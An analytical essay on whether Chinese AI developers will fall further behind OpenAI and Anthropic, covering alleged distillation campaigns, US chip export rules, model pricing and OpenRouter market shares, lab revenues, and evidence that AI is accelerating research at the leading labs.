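OpenAI told American lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

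Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February, including Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and is now better known as Z.ai, as CyberScoop reports. In September, OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

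Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, some customers judged Kimi by answers that Claude had written. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't have this problem, because CAISI tested the published weights on its own servers.

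DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

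Distillation is standard practice and isn't illegal. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it authorised when a company distils its own models or when an open model's licence allows it. The American labs object to distillation without permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that people wrongly take these advances as evidence that export controls don't work. Anthropic competes with these labs and lobbies for tighter controls, and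 outsiders can't check its counts.

If each exchange held 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 0.75 trillion tokens, or 2% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 0.002%. Distillation with so little text can't replace pretraining.

Answers from a rival's model could matter a great deal in later training, which needs far fewer examples. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them and made 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a lab short of chips because it pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

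How much a model gains from training on another model's answers probably depends on how strong it already is and what those answers contain. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found that imitators picked up ChatGPT's style but few of its abilities, and that starting from a better pretrained model helped far more. Anthropic now says its own research shows large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, including gains in subjects the exchanges barely covered. Earlier imitators such as Koala and Vicuna were small models trained on short chat answers, while today's Chinese labs start from strong pretrained models and want the other model's whole chain of reasoning. This explanation fits DeepSeek's experience with its own models, where R1's reasoning notably improved V3's.

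An outsider still learns less from a model than its owner can. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding and then distilling them into one model. As that model generates an answer, DeepSeek can compare its probability for every possible next token with the specialist's. A rival distilling a closed model gets only the words it outputs, and leading labs now hide or summarise much of the reasoning. Rivals also can't distil models they have no access to. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

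Distillation therefore helps a rival match released models quickly but does little to help it surpass them. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### Whether the lag will grow to nine months

In late 2026 the United States restricted both main ways around the chip shortage. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 covers data centres outside the United States that use American chips. According to KIberblick, delivering American chips to such a centre requires an export licence if the centre supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That is little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need over a year to pretrain V4 Pro. Over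 the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil.

Both measures seem to be having an effect. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot has started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, Constantin reports. If it lost all its overseas compute, Moonshot would expect to release major models a year or more apart instead of six months, with Kimi K4 arriving around mid-2027. These accounts come from anonymous insiders, but Tencent has said publicly that its next model will be late. Wei Sun, an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), blames the chip controls.

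The delays are the best evidence so far that distillation and foreign chips mattered to these labs. They can't show which mattered more, because both became scarcer at about the same time.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Moonshot's release schedule shows how that could happen even if its new models are no further behind the leaders at release than its current one was. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot published its weights. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next model came out, and would average six. With a year between releases, it would grow to fifteen months and average nine.

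However, smaller updates and other labs' models interrupt the growth in the lag. K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days after K3's weights were released and cut the lag to 64 days. The best Chinese model would be nine months behind on average only if all the leading Chinese labs slowed down together.

Chinese-made chips are the main reason to doubt that Chinese labs will remain short of compute. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that runs on them, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the parameters of the DeepSeek V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware. These cases show that Chinese chips are usable, but not that there are enough of them. China has received only about a tenth of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, including the chips it made itself. *Adversarial Distillation*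 (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes China's compute deficit as large and growing. China's compute can increase quickly and still fall further behind. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its earlier pace only in 2028, so it apparently doesn't expect domestic chips to fill the gap soon.

An average lag of nine months during 2027 is therefore plausible for a lab such as Moonshot that depends on rented foreign chips. It is less likely for the best Chinese model at any given time, because it would take only one lab with enough domestic chips to keep that lag shorter. A nine-month lag would also be close to the recent one, since CAISI had already put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind before the new rule existed.

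## Whether buyers move to cheaper models

A rival that stays six or nine months behind can still take the leaders' profits if enough customers find its models good enough. During 2026, many software developers moved routine work to cheaper models, which now process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. The leading labs' revenue still grew, because total demand grew faster than they lost share and because customers kept paying more to use the best models for hard tasks. OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September, but the reported reasons involve its own latest model and Anthropic more than cheap rivals.

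### What a price war would require

The usual argument depends on three steps, any of which may not happen: customers move their work to the cheaper model, the leaders cut their prices to keep their remaining customers, and the profit left over is too small to pay for the next model.

Customers will switch to a cheaper model only if it finishes their work at a lower total cost, including the cost of failed attempts, checking and changing systems. Even if they do switch, a leading developer that loses share in a growing market may earn more than before. For example, if its share falls from 60% to 20% while total spending grows sixfold, its revenue doubles.

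Prices also have to fall on the work that buyers don't move. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models can lower these prices without winning much of the market, presumably because a large customer can get a discount by showing that it could leave. But that threat works only for tasks the cheaper model can do, so a leader may still be able to charge high prices for the hardest ones. Finally, investors have to refuse to cover the shortfall, and so far they have covered very large ones.

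### Where the tokens go

OpenRouter sells access to models from nearly every developer, and a buyer can switch between them by changing one line of code. In July 2026, Axios reported that the five most used models there were all Chinese and open-weight, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* has estimates of weekly use, in trillions of tokens:

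| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies' share fell sharply in the first half of 2026, but their closed models processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January. So buyers mostly used the cheaper models for new work, although some of that work might otherwise have gone to the four companies.

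Token shares also exaggerate how much money has moved to cheaper models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* adds that they took 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, a 23% share of tokens sold at the closed-model price would have brought in about 70% of the revenue. This estimate is rough because prices have changed and the other 77% includes some closed models from smaller developers.

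OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market, just under 1% of all paid use of language models by Nagle and Yue's estimate. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), its traffic comes disproportionately from programming tools and from apps in which people chat with fictional characters. It leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and the leading labs' own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than almost anyone else, so its figures probably show the upper end of the share that cheap models have won.

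Other evidence suggests that the shift isn't confined to OpenRouter. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is nearly five times OpenRouter's total in July and twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. But OpenAI's volume may have grown in the almost five months between the two figures, and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT.

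Lindy, a start-up, reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Other companies, such as Coinbase and Harvey, have replaced only some of their closed models. Kong's chief executive told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the leading models were "too expensive". One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

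### Price per token and cost per finished task

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs a lot of them. The table gives list prices per million tokens in July 2026, along with what Artificial Analysis paid to run its whole set of tests on each model:

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of all tests | Output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
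| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less, apparently because Sol used about a third fewer output tokens. K3 produced about 130 million output tokens for $1,950, and the remaining $487 of its bill would pay for about 162 million input tokens. If Sol processed the same amount of input, that cost $812, and the remaining $2,631 of its bill paid for about 88 million output tokens. Sol also produced output tokens twice as fast.

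The customer wants a finished task, and some attempts fail. Ignoring everything else, the cost per finished task is

cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

An attempt with K3 costs about 71% as much as one with Sol, so K3 is cheaper per completed task if it succeeds more than about 71% as often. If Sol completes 80% of a customer's tasks, K3 has to complete more than about 57% to be cheaper.

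That changes if somebody has to check the work. Suppose an attempt costs $1.00 with Sol and $0.71 with K3, and an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each one. If Sol succeeds 80% of the time and K3 70%, a finished task costs $7.50 with Sol ($6.00 / 0.8) and $8.16 with K3 ($5.71 / 0.7). In this invented example, even a free model would have to succeed at least two-thirds of the time to match Sol's cost per finished task. This helps explain why a company might pay Anthropic's prices for difficult programming but use a cheap model to sort documents that nobody will check individually.

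Customers can also save money without leaving American developers. xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less to test than GLM-5.2. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from OpenAI, at $6.00 per million output tokens, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $4.25, slightly less than GLM-5.2. So some of the business that leaves a leading lab's best model stays with the same company at a lower price.

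### How much buyers pay for quality

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter's weekly figures to estimate how buyers weigh quality against price. In simplified form, they fitted

ln(s / s₀) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × ln(price) + other terms

where s is a model's share of tokens and s₀ is the combined share of free models and models too obscure to match with test results. One unit of capability is one standard deviation among the models on sale. The other terms cover such things as speed and the developer's identity.

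In most uses, the average model that people paid for improved by roughly one unit a year. A follower six months behind therefore trails by about half a unit, which by this formula divides its share by 3.9 (e^1.37). To offset that on price alone, it would have to charge about a seventh as much. Open models on OpenRouter cost about an eighth as much as closed ones in 2025, so by this estimate their discount was just large enough to offset a six-month lag.

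The required discount could be smaller, because the formula understates how strongly buyers respond to price if expensive models have advantages that the tests miss, such as reliability. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports a much weaker response, in which a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that comparison doesn't hold quality fixed, and cheaper models are usually worse, so it can't show that buyers ignore price.

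Quality matters more to buyers in some uses than in others. Zhang and colleagues estimated its effect separately for each use and found that one additional unit of capability multiplied a model's share by about 20 in programming, 9 in finance, 4.5 in legal work and less than 2 in trivia. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. This favors the leaders, because the largest use is also the one where buyers care most about quality.

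Leading models don't keep their customers for long. A leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in the first year. Newer models from other developers, including both leading labs and cheap followers, took about four-fifths of what it lost. Almost none of the loss came from price cuts on existing models.

The price of a given level of capability falls mainly because better models arrive at the same price. It fell by about 71% a year, but the average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17%. Buyers took most of the gain as better models, although they could have kept the old quality and saved most of their money.

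### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and charges some of the highest prices, so it should suffer early if customers are leaving for cheaper models. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's stock-market prospectus. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026).

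But most of this growth came before customers had a good substitute. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic successful. Both became available only in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, about when one would expect the new models to have an effect.

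Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other reasons for the slowdown. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, worried about how it retained data from Fable, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The prospectus shows some pressure on prices. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue growth over the second quarter by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion. This effect is noticeable but small, and a developer might have cut some of those prices even without cheap rivals, because newer models cost less to run. Even at the slower growth rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

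Anthropic could still pay for new models. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion.

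Anthropic is most exposed to a later fall in prices. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It would still owe most of that if cheap models forced it to halve its prices. According to Patience, two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, so one company's decision to switch could cut its revenue substantially.

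### OpenAI's stall

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Its revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. The stall may be temporary, since annualized revenue is extrapolated from recent sales and two months is a short time.

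Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter at $13.5 billion. With revenue of $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

People close to OpenAI attribute the stall largely to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and to existing customers not spending more. Forlini also mentions strong competition from Anthropic for business customers and from Google's new Neon model. But Neon came out only in late November, so it can't explain much of a two-month stall.

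Cheap models are probably a smaller cause of OpenAI's missing growth. Anthropic faces the same cheap rivals and has an adjusted profit, and OpenAI grew by 50% in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out. Still, customers' spending would look flat in this way if they kept their OpenAI contracts but sent new work to an open-weight model. No published figures show where the missing growth went.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned. It has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing the amount it wanted. If its revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would reach the point where investors decide whether it can afford to keep up. Competition from Anthropic could be the main cause, but cheap models would make it harder for OpenAI to recover by raising prices.

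### What the leaders keep if models become alike

Even if all developers had equally good models, they could not all serve the same number of customers. Epoch AI researchers Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of June 1, 2026. If so, a developer that already has plenty of chips can take on customers whom others have to turn away.

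Hosts of open-weight models need chips too. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Outside hosts can add capacity, but they rent chips in the same tight market. Anthropic says that short-term compute costs it "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and a small host that can't commit to years of payments probably faces a similar premium. A chip shortage therefore limits how far hosts can cut the price of using open-weight models. If the industry built too many chips, hosts would have spare capacity and compete much harder on price.

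The leaders are also designing chips to lower their costs. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, says that OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, delivered more tokens per unit of power than the commercial systems in a public comparison. The chip also ran the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 well. This shows a limit to the advantage, because a cloud company with its own efficient chips can use them to serve such models cheaply. Microsoft's next chip for running models is planned for 2027, and Patience expects it to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI.

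Distribution may protect the leaders for longer. A customer who leaves Claude Code or ChatGPT has to reconnect other software, set permissions again and give up the history the product uses to personalise answers. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier that is legally responsible for their data. A downloaded model doesn't come with one, though an American company hosting it could offer some of the same guarantees. Lindy's move shows that a large enough saving can outweigh such obstacles.

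Google is trying to keep customers whichever model they prefer. Its Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Patience argues that whoever makes this choice for a business controls the relationship with that customer. A company in that position could send easy jobs to a cheap model and keep part of the savings, so cheaper models might raise its profits.

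Customers also supply data that rivals can't easily buy. Their corrections and abandoned attempts show a developer where its model fails, and Friar says use of OpenAI's products feeds improvements throughout its system. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps. If user data were decisive, OpenAI should have been very hard to catch, since it has the most consumer subscribers. Anthropic still overtook it in quarterly revenue, though part of the difference may come from accounting, because Anthropic counts some sales through partners in full.

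Companies that sell little besides a model, including many of the cheap rivals, have the least protection. When Moonshot released K3, shares in Z.ai fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax by 17% in two days. Futures tied to OpenAI fell by 5% and those tied to Anthropic by 2%. Other news also moved markets on those days, and trading in the futures may have been thin, but investors apparently thought K3 would hurt other Chinese developers most.

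Quartz reports that none of the Chinese developers it discusses is making money from open models yet. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, less than Anthropic took in every three days that quarter. In a long price war, the followers could run out of money before the leaders, unless a richer company or a government pays for their next models.

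## Whether faster progress at the leading labs will widen the gap

The leading labs' models now do part of the work of developing their successors. If better models do more of that work, the leaders could extend their lead over rivals with weaker models. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up in 2026, but it is uncertain how much AI contributed. Followers can also rent or download capable research agents, although most have far fewer chips for experiments. The gap in capability will therefore probably grow, though followers may not fall more months behind.

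### How a lead could compound

The main evidence comes from METR, which spent several months examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

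Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, had not expected this so soon. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of it happening by November 2026 at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world but no AI.

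The leading labs also use new models internally before releasing them, so their researchers have better models to help them than the labs sell. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

Faster progress at the leading labs can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the time by which followers lag. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own model is. The follower then reaches every stage six months after the leader, including the stages at which AI speeds up its research. If models improve by 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag equals 7 points, and if they improve twice as fast, it equals 14.

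The follower's lag in months grows only if it advances more slowly than the leader did from the same level. If it is 20% slower, it needs 15 months to cover each 12 months of the leader's progress, so its lag grows by three months each time. A shortage of chips could slow the follower down, and access to the leader's models or methods would speed it up.

### Limits on the feedback

If the chips available for experiments limit progress, a thousand extra AI researchers will mostly wait for results. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic figures count against the most extreme version of this view, because the pace of progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. The figures are consistent with a milder version, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

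Even with enough chips, good ideas may become harder to find. In a separate analysis, Davidson describes a common way to model this, with the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes algorithms about 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2). AI that does all the research can then do more than twice as much of it in the next round, so progress accelerates even on a fixed number of chips. If r is 0.8, the same doubling makes algorithms only about 1.7 times as efficient, and each round adds less than the one before. Methods that help only at large scale could make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware, though Davidson thinks the effect is small. He considers the recent evidence a moderate reason to expect acceleration, but still thinks progress might not accelerate.

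A slowdown at the frontier would help the followers, since they would have less to catch up on. They would also benefit if the leaders' findings spread, as the idea of reasoning models did within months. The leaders are trying to prevent this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lifland and colleagues doubt that the leaders can keep their findings secret. They think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights. In that case, the leader's faster research would also speed up the follower.

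### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI published different evidence in November 2026, the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, although Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. These are the values for some of the models, including figures that Anthropic's Kaplan used in his reply:

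| Model | Pretraining loss |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| o3 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |

At a loss of 0.91, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and at 0.76, about 47%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

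*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out one unreleased model, which has an even lower loss, according to Mowshowitz. If compute grew by the same factor every year, scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead.

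The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's fits range from about four to ten. The slower line also averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out months apart, and then hardly moved in the nearly three years to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. A single line from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026 would fall by about 0.06 a year. On that view, OpenAI's progress in 2026 was still fast, but the years before were unusually slow.

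Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Why the two labs' losses are not comparable

Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. A model also predicts code better when its style matches the code it saw in training.

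A model's average loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models process the same passage, and each has a total loss of 225. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 225 longer tokens has an average of 1.00. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting loss per byte, as Magic did.

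This may even distort comparisons within OpenAI's own series, since GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If they don't, and the newer tokens are longer, the later models look worse than they should, and OpenAI made more progress between 2023 and 2025 than the flat line suggests. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

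### What loss misses

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of progress that loss does not capture. OpenAI released them 11 months apart, and loss fell by only 0.002 between them, which would have taken about five weeks even on the slow trend before 2026. Capability rose 22 points, from 127 to 149, in the figures Kaplan used, although Epoch AI lists o3 at 147. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and a 22-point rise at that rate would have taken more than three and a half years.

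In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can write out many steps, check them and try again before it answers. According to OpenAI, this kind of reasoning does not reduce pretraining loss. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

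In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times as fast as before, but its capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 8 points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by about 14 in the next nine months, to GPT-6 Astra, which is only about one and a half times as fast. METR sees no clear break in the trend on either Epoch AI's index or its own.

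METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll. A lab can raise test scores by improving this skill while its models' loss barely changes, as OpenAI did with o3. If the lab later concentrates on pretraining, loss may fall quickly without a matching rise in scores. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, but if it is right, the sevenfold figure is a poor measure of how quickly the leaders are pulling ahead, and the followers' lag on general indexes is a better one.

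### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Help from AI is one possible explanation. Models can write the code for experiments, look for errors in training runs and sort training text. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to pretraining efficiency than better model designs. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the work of improving data consists of trying different data and measuring the result. Automated researchers could do that well. However, this explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because large training runs usually take three or four months. OpenAI must therefore have done much of the research behind its early 2026 models in 2025, with weaker assistants.

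gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research, and then made a few quick increases in scale with chips it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

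The data fit this account fairly well. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from February 2025, so the first part of the fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a larger model. The rest of the fall, from about 0.88 to 0.76, took the loss below that level.

A rough calculation also suggests that OpenAI could have achieved the whole fall in loss, from 0.90 to 0.76, without AI help. The result depends on the loss a perfect predictor would have on OpenAI's code, which nobody has published. If that loss is 0.5, the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found implies that the fall takes about 16 times the effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods). If it is 0.6, the fall takes about 59 times. With a training run ten times larger, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6 to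 6. Two years of normal research would supply a factor of about 7 at the 2.7-fold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. The tenfold increase is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of its runs.

More compute and delayed research are therefore enough to explain the acceleration, although AI may well have contributed to the most recent models. Which explanation is right matters a lot for competition. If OpenAI was mostly using up a backlog, the rapid fall should end when the backlog runs out. More compute would favour the richest labs, as it usually does. Only help from AI would let a lab use its lead to get further ahead.

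The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose acceleration may be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, or the result of a larger model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump as the only explanation, and dprkay agrees that using Mythos internally probably helped. But if there was a jump, AI help would explain less of the improvement. METR may have better evidence in the material that Anthropic redacted.

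### How much research AI can do

Anthropic has published a graph of how far AI has automated the company's research tasks over time. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if that trend continued, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027. They also extrapolated from people's reports of how much more productive AI makes them and got mid-2028, though they warn that such reports may be too optimistic.

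Both dates depend on AI taking over the remaining tasks as steadily as it took over the earlier ones. It may not, because the remaining tasks could be the hardest to automate.

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. If AI chose them better than people do, a lab would need fewer experiments to reach the same findings, and a shortage of chips would hold it back less.

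METR's tests suggest that models' judgement is still weak. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included some tasks with no simple way to check the answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

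Reinforcement learning has improved models in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models are therefore probably better at research with a measurable goal than at deciding what the goal should be. Much language model research has a measurable goal, such as a lower loss or a higher score for the same compute, so AI could considerably speed up a lab's progress with known methods before it can find a new one, such as the one Sutskever is looking for.

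### Who else can use research agents

Any developer that can buy access to a leading lab's public models can use them for its own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba has done this with Claude. Trailing developers can also download open-weight models, though these are usually some months behind the leading models.

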